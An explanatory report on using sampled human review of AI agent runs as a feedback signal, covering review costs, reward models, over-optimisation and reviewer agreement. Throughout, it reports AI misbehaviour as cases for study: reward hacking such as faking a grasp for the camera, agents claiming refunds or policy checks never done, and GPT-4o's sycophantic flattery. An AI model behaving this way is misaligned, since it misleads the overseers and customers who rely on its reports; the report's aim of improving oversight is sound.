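# Human review of sampled agent behaviour as a feedback signal: cost, coverage and where it is most valuable

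## What is sampled human review, and why not review everything?

Sampled human review means having people read and judge part of an AI system's work, then using their judgements to train the system, measure how often it fails or correct its mistakes. This report is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Agents do far more work than people can read, so those who build and deploy them have to decide which part people should review and what to do about the rest.

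The unit of review is the run, the full record of what an agent did on one task. Research papers often call it a trajectory, and engineers call it a transcript or a trace. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) studies retail customer service, where a run holds the customer's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. A first batch of 32 runs yielded 973 separate records of agent behaviour, about 30 a run, and any of them may be where the run went wrong. The failed runs of search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) were longer, averaging 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. The researchers considered reading each one end to end "prohibitively slow", so they had a language model propose likely trouble spots before the human annotators began.

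A reviewer also can't safely read only the last message. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

### An agent with 100,000 cases a week

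Suppose an agent closes 100,000 refund and account cases a week for a large retailer. A careful review of one run would take a person 20 minutes at $60 an hour, or $20 per review. An automated judge, an AI model that rates runs in place of a person, would cost $0.10 a run. These figures are round-number assumptions, and 20 minutes may be an overestimate, since human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of fabricated claims in industrial agents' runs, spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each run.

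| Who reviews what, each week | Runs | Hours of reading | Full-time reviewers (40 hours) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, every run | 100,000 | 33,333 | 833 | $2,000,000 |
| People, 10% of runs | 10,000 | 3,333 | 83 | $200,000 |
| People, 1% of runs | 1,000 | 333 | 8 | $20,000 |
| Automated judge, every run | 100,000 | none | none | $10,000 |

Reviewing everything would take about 33,000 hours a week, the work of about 830 people. Halving the time per review would still require more than 400. A company with that many people competent to judge refund cases could probably have them handle a good share of the cases directly, so the agent would save it little. A 1% sample needs about eight reviewers, which a firm of this size can manage.

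The firm gives up coverage, which is the share of the agent's runs, and of the kinds of situation it handles, that reviewers see. The two shares can differ a lot. A random 1% of runs will include most everyday kinds of situation many times over, but in most weeks it will include no examples of a kind that comes up 50 times a week.

### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a well-known source for the idea that human judgement is limited and training should make the most of it. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight and lists it among five practical research problems. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers care about something like the verdict of a user who has spent a few hours looking over the result, but nobody has a few hours to spare for every training example. The designers therefore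 rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals follow the real goal imperfectly, which leaves room for reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for a floor without visible dirt can score well by hiding the mess under a rug.

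The paper frames the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for each attempt at the task (an episode) or for each step within it. In the semi-supervised form, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or steps, although its performance on all of them still counts. These can be chosen at random, or, in the active version that Amodei and colleagues found more interesting, the agent can ask to see the reward wherever this would help it learn most, while trying to make few requests.

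Reviewing today's agents involves much the same choice, though people or monitoring software usually make it. Random sampling picks each run with a known probability, while targeted sampling picks runs that look uncertain, unusual or consequential.

An easy way to handle the unrewarded episodes is to discard them and train on the rest. The 2016 paper uses this as its baseline and expects it to be very slow. The aim is to learn from the unrewarded episodes too, almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a reward. To do this, the agent needs proxies, which are signals that predict the reward and are easier to obtain, and it needs to learn when they are reliable. The robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation quite well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and usually good enough.

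One way to build a proxy is to train a model on the episodes with known rewards and use it to estimate the rewards for the rest. When the known rewards come from people, the model is usually called a reward model, and it predicts how people would rate behaviour they have not reviewed. It is often trained on preference labels, each recording a human judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another.

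Amodei and colleagues also proposed testing whether an agent that receives its reward on only a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as quickly as one rewarded on every episode. They suggested starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where they expected the agent to succeed. Atari games would come next, then harder tasks in which a person would supply the rewards directly.

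### What came of the 10% question

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) reported agents that learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. The active version developed separately. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent incurs a fixed penalty each time it looks at its reward, and tries to maximise total reward minus total penalties. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied which part of a fixed set of recorded behaviour to label, and found that no single rule of thumb worked best in every environment they tried. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) kept the labels they collected, fitted a reward model to them, and came close to the results of full labelling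 with few labels.

The closest evidence we have for language models is from *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *DE-Venus* trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with answers for only 10% of them. The model scored 47.9% on mathematics benchmarks, against 46.7% for the same model trained with every answer. However, that was the best result from seven methods for using the problems without answers, and another method designed for the same setting reached only 43.8%.

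*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of unlabelled attempts by giving small language models true rewards on only 20% of their attempts at mathematics, coding and general questions. On the larger model, discarding the other 80% led to an average score of 75.7. Predicting the missing rewards, with a model fitted to the labelled fifth, raised this to 77.0, while true rewards throughout led to 79.1. The paper reports that labelling a fifth of the attempts achieves 97% of the fully labelled score. This is correct but makes prediction look more useful than it was, since discarding the unlabelled attempts already achieves 96%. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between discarding those attempts and labelling them all was closed by prediction, which was about two fifths on the larger model and about 70% on the smaller one. A cruder method, which assigned rewards to the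 attempts on which the model was most confident, scored 72.6, worse than discarding those attempts.

Most of these labels were exact, because a program could check the answers. Human opinion is harder to predict, and when Luo and colleagues used people's preferences between chatbot answers as the reward, the recovered share fell to a little under a third. None of these experiments involved an agent handling a customer's account over dozens of steps, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to that kind of work. Still, it seems that labelling a modest share can teach a model much of what full labelling would, if the predictions about the rest are good.

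Automated judges are the other cheap proxy in wide use. Unlike a reward model, which learns from human ratings, a judge is typically a general-purpose language model given written instructions about what to look for. The retailer could have a judge rate every run twice for the price of human review on 1% of them. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, the main weakness of plain judges is that they score a fixed packet of evidence and cannot fetch what is missing. If the packet contains the conversation but not the payment record, the judge cannot distinguish a completed refund from one the agent only announced. Newer judges are agents themselves and can run checks before giving a verdict.

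Anthropic advises teams to calibrate model-based graders closely against human experts and to keep reading a sample of transcripts every week, though it concedes that manual reading "doesn't scale". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses AI to review transcripts. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes searching them for cases where a model had cheated on a test.

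### Review afterwards and approval beforehand

The review described so far happens after the agent has acted. Approval before action is a separate arrangement, in which a person must agree before the agent takes a particular step, such as issuing a refund above $500. Approval can prevent a mistake, which sampled review cannot do in the run being reviewed. It also makes the agent wait and takes up somebody's time at every such step, whether or not anything is wrong. If the retailer required one approval per case, at a minute each, the approvals would occupy about 40 people full-time. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an agent may take too many risky actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. Approval is then workable only if the agent can tell which of its steps are dangerous and has something safe to do while it waits.

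Surveys tend not to separate sampled review from other kinds of human evaluation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked practitioners how they evaluate their deployed agents. Of the 31 who answered, 74% relied on people and 52% on automated judges, with many using both. The 74% includes experts who grade outputs during development as well as engineers who decide, case by case, whether to act on an agent's recommendation. It is good evidence that human judgement is still central, but we can't infer much from it about how common sampled review is.

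### Teaching, measuring and catching

A team can put a reviewed sample to three uses, and a sample that is good for one may be nearly worthless for another.

When review is used to teach the agent, the judgements become training data, and the sample can be as lopsided as the trainers like, so long as the agent can learn from it. The sample should be on-policy, meaning that it comes from the current version of the agent, because reviewers who read runs from an older version or another model may spend their time on mistakes the current agent does not make. Many deployed agents are never trained on reviewers' judgements. In 14 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, the team used an off-the-shelf model without further training, so reviewers' findings could affect the agent only through changes to its instructions, tools or limits.

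Measurement means estimating the failure rate, the share of runs that a careful reviewer would judge unacceptable. This requires random sampling, or at least known probabilities of selection. If the retailer's reviewers read only the cases that customers complained about, they would find plenty of failures but would not learn how the agent does on the other cases. Human review can also measure how accurate an automated judge is. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a company that used an automated judge to evaluate its business agents and repeatedly audited the judge's verdicts against independent human labels on live traffic.

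Catching means finding particular faults while someone can still fix them, such as a refund sent to the wrong account or a customer locked out by mistake. Speed matters, and so does coverage, because faults in unread runs go uncorrected. If 2% of the retailer's runs are unacceptable, there are 2,000 bad runs a week, and a random 1% sample will contain about 20 of them. That is enough to give a fair idea of the failure rate, but it doesn't help the customers affected by the other 1,980. Catching therefore relies on targeted sampling, often after an automated judge has screened every run. In high-stakes uses, where a single bad action can do serious harm that is hard to undo, even a prompt catch may come too late, so the case for requiring approval before the agent acts is stronger.

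Some teams already divide their reviewers' time this way. Pan and colleagues describe deployments in which a judge attaches a confidence score to each of the agent's responses. Low-confidence cases go to experts, who can correct them. The experts also receive a random sample of high-confidence cases, from which the team learns how often the judge is wrong when its confidence score is high.

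## How does a reviewed sample become a training signal?

Developers usually turn reviewers' judgements into a training signal by fitting a reward model to them and training the agent on the reward model's predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* popularised this procedure in 2017 with games and simulated robots. Language model developers later adopted it as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time.

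### The 2017 feedback loop

The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from the reward model, whose predictions are little better than guesses at first. Meanwhile, software cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. The software then refits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the agent continues training with the updated model.

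Because the questions continue throughout training, people judge the agent's current behaviour as well as its early behaviour. The researchers asked most often early on, when the reward model had the most to learn. Once the agent had practised for twice as long, they asked about half as often.

### From choices to rewards

The researchers asked people for comparisons because their comparisons were more consistent than their scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, converts these comparisons into the numbers that training requires. It works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

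The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of behaviour. Let R₁ be the sum of these predictions over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. Then:

P(person prefers first clip) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. If R₁ is 1.2 and R₂ is 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 69%.

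To fit the reward model, the software compares such predictions with what people chose. Each comparison contributes a loss, which is large when the choice was unexpected:

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the person's choice)

The loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37, if the person picks the first clip, and −ln(0.31), or 1.17, if they pick the second. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss. Unexpected answers have more influence, and in this example an answer that goes against the model's prediction changes the two sums about twice as much as one that matches it.

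The formula doesn't allow for careless mistakes. When one clip is obviously better, the predicted chance of the opposite answer is close to zero, but people still occasionally press the wrong button. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05. This barely changes the example above, where 69% becomes 67%, but it matters a lot when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, the original formula gives a wrong answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000 and a loss of 10. With the allowance, the chance is 5% and the loss is 3, so one slip distorts the reward model less.

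A method for rating chess players can work here because the reward model predicts from features that many responses share. This matters because a response from a language model usually appears in only one comparison, while a chess player has many games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that one comparison is far too little to rate each response separately. They also argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly for uses such as picking the best of several.

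Sun and colleagues found no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. This could matter to the retailer, because each live case happens once and leaves no second run for comparison. The retailer could replay cases in a test system, or reviewers could compare runs from different cases. The second option is cheaper, but reviewers may struggle to consistently weigh a decent run on a hard case against a good run on an easy one.

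### What the loop achieved, and what each part contributed

The contractors in 2017 read a description of one or two sentences and then took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, which is very quick by current standards. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning, and on Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the comparable algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

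The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gained about 70 hours of experience. At one or two seconds a clip, the evaluator would have watched between half an hour and an hour of footage. Writing a reward function by hand took the team two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

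The researchers removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using labels generated from the true reward. On the robot tasks, showing the rater single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore used clips of that length.

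Fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The standard method also trained several reward models and had people judge the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random. The team also tested a single reward model and weaker safeguards against overfitting, but the most important result came from changing when people gave their answers.

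### Why a reward model goes stale

In this version, the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning of training and then trained the agent against a fixed reward model. The agent performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. On Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

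This happened because the labelled clips showed only how the agent had played earlier in training. Rater error can't be the cause, because the labels came from the game's own score. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so early clips probably teach a reward model much more about losing than about winning. Once the agent has learned not to lose, it reaches situations that those clips hardly cover.

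The same could happen to the retailer. Suppose the early agent often issues refunds without checking the returns policy, and reviewers prefer runs where it says it has checked. The reward model learns to score runs higher when they mention the policy. After more training, the agent mentions the policy in every run, even when it never opened the policy page. No reviewer has seen such a run, so the reward model continues to score it highly.

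*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows mathematically that a reward model may become less accurate as the agent changes, even with unlimited labels on the original agent's behaviour. The model can't match human judgement perfectly everywhere, and training makes it as accurate as possible on the original agent's behaviour. Its remaining errors may fall on the agent's new behaviour.

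Training also tends to find those errors, because it favours any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour the reward model overrates. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the quality that people care about levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking in which the agent exploits mistakes in a learned model rather than in a hand-written rule.

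### How far a set of labels can take the agent

Measuring over-optimisation with human reviewers would require a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They had it label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against the smaller reward models. They could then check every result against the large reward model's score, which they treated as the truth.

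The true score rose at first and then fell. For the simplest method, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, the curve was:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the original model's behaviour. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that rate. The score peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero.

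More labels raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once didn't. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. That threshold comes from one set of models and tasks, and 700 comparisons were enough for the simulated robots of 2017. If the 2,000 threshold did apply to the retailer, 1,000 reviewed runs a week would make 500 separate pairs, so it would take a month to collect enough for the first useful reward model.

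A newer result describes how the benefit grows after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement, which for large numbers of labels is roughly:

maximum gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the trainers allow, and σ is how much the quality of responses varies. The fraction p is the share of all possible responses that could be answers to a given prompt, and it reflects how widely a label is useful. The reasoning resembles choosing the best of M random candidates, where the best of 100 is better than the best of 10, but far less than ten times better.

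If every label is relevant to every case (p = 1), going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 30%. When labels carry over poorly from one kind of case to another, the limit is lower, but each additional label raises it by a larger proportion. The formula also implies that once K exceeds ln(pM), further change in the agent can't bring any more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Doubling M adds only 0.7 to the logarithm, so twice as many labels justify only slightly more training. The predicted curve closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, though the labels again came from a large reward model and the responses were single answers, not agent runs.

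### Keeping the reward model current

The obvious remedy is to collect new labels as the agent changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of labelling, refitting and training with small language models. In the first round, the true score collapsed when the model moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even far from that point, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

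Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they fitted the reward model to the labels from every round, rather than only the newest. The advice to review on-policy data still holds, so the retailer should have people read runs from the current agent, but it can keep last month's judgements too. It may also be wise to restart training from the original model each time the reward model improves. This was the most reliable approach in the simulation, where models that continued from an over-optimised version struggled to recover.

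When new labels are too expensive, developers can reuse old ones. Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons that resembled the current model's output. On a summarisation task, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 63% of the time after standard training and 74% after two such refits, with no new labels. However, the method also changed the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, measuring distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. In a separate single-run test, that change alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Reweighting seems useful, but it can't help the retailer much if last month's agent almost never did what this month's agent does.

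Fresh labels are also limited by what the reviewer can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More judgements from the same camera would have rewarded the trick again. The team added visual cues to help people judge depth.

### One verdict, thirty steps

It is usually clear which behaviour a person is judging in a two-second clip, but a customer-service run may have 30 steps, and a verdict of "unacceptable" doesn't identify the step at fault. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of how training assigns credit, the widely used algorithm GRPO gives every token in a run the same credit. GRPO has the agent attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group. If the retailer's agent verifies the customer's identity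 correctly, misreads the delivery date at step 12 and wrongly refuses a refund, training discourages the identity check along with the misreading. This should largely even out over thousands of runs, since identity checks also appear in good runs, but a reviewed sample may be smaller than that.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single verdict on a run leaves out. Annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed agent runs, an average of 7.6 per run. Only one error in each run was critical, meaning it was the earliest one whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors themselves.

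One way to score steps is to have reviewers label them and use the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole run. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) mentions two recent examples for agents: Web-Shepherd, trained on annotated web-browsing runs, and AgentPRM, which scores each step's promise and progress. It also cites evidence from work on reasoning that trained step scorers do worse than ordinary prompted language models on material unlike their training data, so they may become outdated too. Its own method takes a second approach, getting step scores from a general-purpose decision model without further training.

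Labelling steps takes a lot of work. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on scoring agents' individual steps, notes that process reward models based on human supervision need large numbers of step labels. Automatic substitutes often replay the task many times from intermediate points to see how it turns out, which takes a lot of computing and is impossible with a live customer.

The alternative is to infer step scores from whole-run verdicts. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does this for chains of reasoning by assuming that a chain is only as good as its worst step. The assumption makes sense for a mathematical proof but looks doubtful for agents, because those in the *TRAJDEBUG* sample often repaired their own errors. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order, notices and goes back may still serve the customer well.

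A compromise is to ask reviewers for a verdict on the run and, if it failed, the critical step. Qi and colleagues had three annotators do this for 400 failed customer-service runs, averaging 29 steps, and 86 failed coding runs, averaging 120. Their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI models did much worse. The best of seven prompted models named the exact step in 53% of the customer-service runs and 17% of the coding runs, and the researchers' own system reached 53% and 24%. This is a reason for the retailer to have people mark the critical step when they are already reading a failed run.

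Whole-run judgements remain useful when the runs differ clearly in quality. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent on about 21,000 pairs of complete runs. For each task, an AI evaluator scored several attempts, and the researchers paired the best two with the worst two. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the agent to make the preferred run more likely and the rejected run less likely, without a separate reward model. People could rank the attempts in place of the AI evaluator. DPO may suit a small reviewed sample, since Ackermann and colleagues found that it did better than methods with a separate reward model when there were few labels, and worse when there were more.

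### Written feedback and corrected attempts

A reviewer who knows why a run failed can explain it in a sentence, such as "the 30 days start at delivery, not at purchase." A reward model trained on preferences is given only the reviewer's choice between two runs, without the explanation.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of keeping the explanation. A model attempts a problem, receives a written critique and tries again. Training then teaches it to give the improved answer without seeing the critique. On a logic puzzle, this raised first-attempt accuracy to 80%, compared with 37% for standard training on right-or-wrong rewards. On competition mathematics problems the gain was much smaller, from 53% to 55%. The content of the critique mattered, since replacing it with a statement that the answer was correct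 or incorrect gave worse results.

When Song and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning over both attempts, the second attempts improved but the first ones barely did, so showing the model critiques during training was not enough. The critiques came from a much larger AI model, and each task required only a single answer. A retailer using this method would need a test system in which the agent could retry the case, and someone would have to check that the second attempt was better before training on it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that needs no second attempt. A model is trained to match responses with the feedback they received, then asked for the kind of response that gets praise.

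Written feedback can also help an agent whose underlying model the company can't train. Qi and colleagues had AI systems diagnose failures on a third of the tasks in a set, put the resulting advice into the agent's instructions and tested it on the other two thirds. With the best system, success on simulated retail tasks rose from 84% to 91%, and on airline tasks from 79% to 85%. The test sets were small, though. The airline percentages match 26 and 28 successes out of 33. Two simpler ways of generating the advice gave mixed results, each lowering the success rate in one of the two customer-service settings. Even plausible advice therefore needs testing on new cases before it goes into the instructions.

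### Repairing rubrics, tests and environments

Reviewers can also improve the system that scores the agent. Many teams score runs with a rubric, a written list of criteria that an automated judge applies. *TRCA* uses rubrics to assign credit to the individual steps of long runs, so a step can earn or lose reward without its own human label.

Suppose the retailer's rubric includes "the agent completes the refund", and the judge accepts any run in which the agent says it has. A reviewer notices that some of these refunds are missing from the payment record. Rejecting one such run adds one label to the sample. Changing the criterion to "the payment record shows the refund", and giving the judge access to that record, corrects the score of every similar run. If the problem affects 0.5% of cases, that is 500 runs a week.

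A badly worded criterion affects just as many scores, so the retailer should first test the new rubric on runs that people have already judged. The rubric should reject the bad runs and still accept the good ones. There is little evidence on how much such repairs improve an agent. The main argument for them is that one correction affects so many scores, and it is strongest for faults that a reviewer can describe clearly. Preference labels are still useful for qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether the agent was patient with a confused customer.

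Automatic tests that supply the reward need the same attention. If a test only searches the agent's final message for the word "refunded", the retailer would do better to change the test so that it queries the payment system than to collect more labels.

An agent sometimes fails because of a fault in its environment, meaning the tools and systems it works with. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded failed runs from annotation if their only cause was a search tool that timed out whatever the query, because the agent was not to blame. Training on those runs as ordinary failures would have penalised the agent for an outage and possibly taught it to avoid searching. When it was unclear whether a failure came from poor reasoning or an unhelpful tool result, the annotators discussed the case until they agreed.

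## What do reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

If a team already has automated tests and user ratings, the usual reason to pay for reviewers as well is that careful readers notice faults these cheaper signals miss. The clearest evidence for this comes from software, where researchers have compared tests with human reviewers on the same code.

### Code that passes the tests

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives agents real problems from open-source projects and grades their code with automated tests. A proposed change to a project's code is called a pull request, or PR. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 patches that five AI models had written for such problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project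 accepts, didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason when they turned one down.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflected personal taste or strictness. To allow for this, METR divided every score by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' overall scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

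Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem, and some solved it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, problems the tests weren't designed to catch. The mix changed from model to model, so review findings go out of date as the agent changes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the reason for many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality.

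The study is better evidence about tests than about today's agents, because its newest model dates from 2025. The agents also had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found few such cases. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work for only one. But the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, so the low figure partly reflects earlier human review.

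The retailer's tests could have the same gap. A test that checks the payment record for the refund will pass a run in which the agent refunded the right amount but wrongly told the customer that the returns period had been shortened. A reviewer who reads the conversation would probably notice the error.

### An update that users liked

User ratings can mislead in a different way. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

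OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got through. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

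OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy either. It launched the model because the quantitative results were good, despite the testers' vague impression that something was off.

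The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its launch tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

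This is a single incident, and the account comes from the company responsible. We don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how much weight such unease deserves in general. The failure of the ratings is easier to learn from. OpenAI used thumbs-up data to train the model, then used the same kind of data to judge whether users liked it. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, both steps have the same bias, so the second can't expose it.

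A retailer that trained its agent on customer satisfaction scores would face this problem, because customers are likely to be pleased with refunds that the policy doesn't allow. Reviewers who know the policy would judge the agent's behaviour independently of those scores. It would also help if they turned any unease into a testable claim, such as "the agent gives in when a customer complains twice", because a specific claim is harder to overrule than a feeling.

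### Seeing a failure and finding its cause

Marking the step at fault makes a verdict more useful for training, but reviewers often disagree about which step it was. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students annotated failed runs from coding, travel planning, web browsing and other work. The runs in the finished collection averaged 156 steps. Annotators marked the root-cause step, defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error and was never corrected. Because many runs involved several agents with different roles, annotators also named the role responsible for the failure.

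For 294 of the runs, the researchers had annotations from more than one student, which gave them 310 pairs to compare.

| How the two annotators' answers compared | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same role | 66.1% |
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than 5 apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

Some of the agreement about roles is probably luck, since always naming the most common role for each type of task would match the final labels 40% of the time. When annotators disagreed about the step, they often seem to have blamed different events altogether, rather than differing over where the same error began. Almost two fifths of pairs of answers were more than 20 steps apart, and counting answers within five steps of each other as a match raised agreement by only 10 percentage points.

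All of these annotators knew that the run had failed. A reviewer can often establish that much by comparing the final state with what the customer asked for and was entitled to. To find the cause, the reviewer has to decide which earlier step, done differently, would have saved the run. In one run from *LongRCA Bench*, a travel-planning agent recorded a nightly price as the total for a two-night stay. Later steps checked the budget several times and corrected a different sum, but not the lodging cost. Someone reading backwards from the bad itinerary reaches the failed checks first and may blame those. In half of the benchmark's runs, at least 48 steps followed the root cause.

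The same thing can happen in a refund case. Suppose the agent misreads the delivery date at step 12, opens the order page again at step 20 without noticing the mistake, and wrongly refuses the refund at step 28. Three reviewers could agree that the refusal was wrong and still mark three different steps. Short runs give reviewers fewer steps to disagree about, and Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on the critical step in their much shorter customer-service runs. The retailer's reviewers should therefore agree more closely than the students did, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

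One remedy is adjudication, where someone more experienced settles the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues kept the answers that annotators agreed on and had two experts go back to the original runs to settle the rest. They then re-examined everything and removed 60 of the 1,200 runs because they were still ambiguous or their labels were invalid or poorly supported. This is a sensible way to build a reference set, but a single official answer can hide a real ambiguity. The annotators for *SearchAuditor* handled this by marking a short span of acceptable steps around the one they chose. The retailer could do the same, or it could train on the marked step only when two reviewers agree on it and otherwise use the verdict for the whole run.

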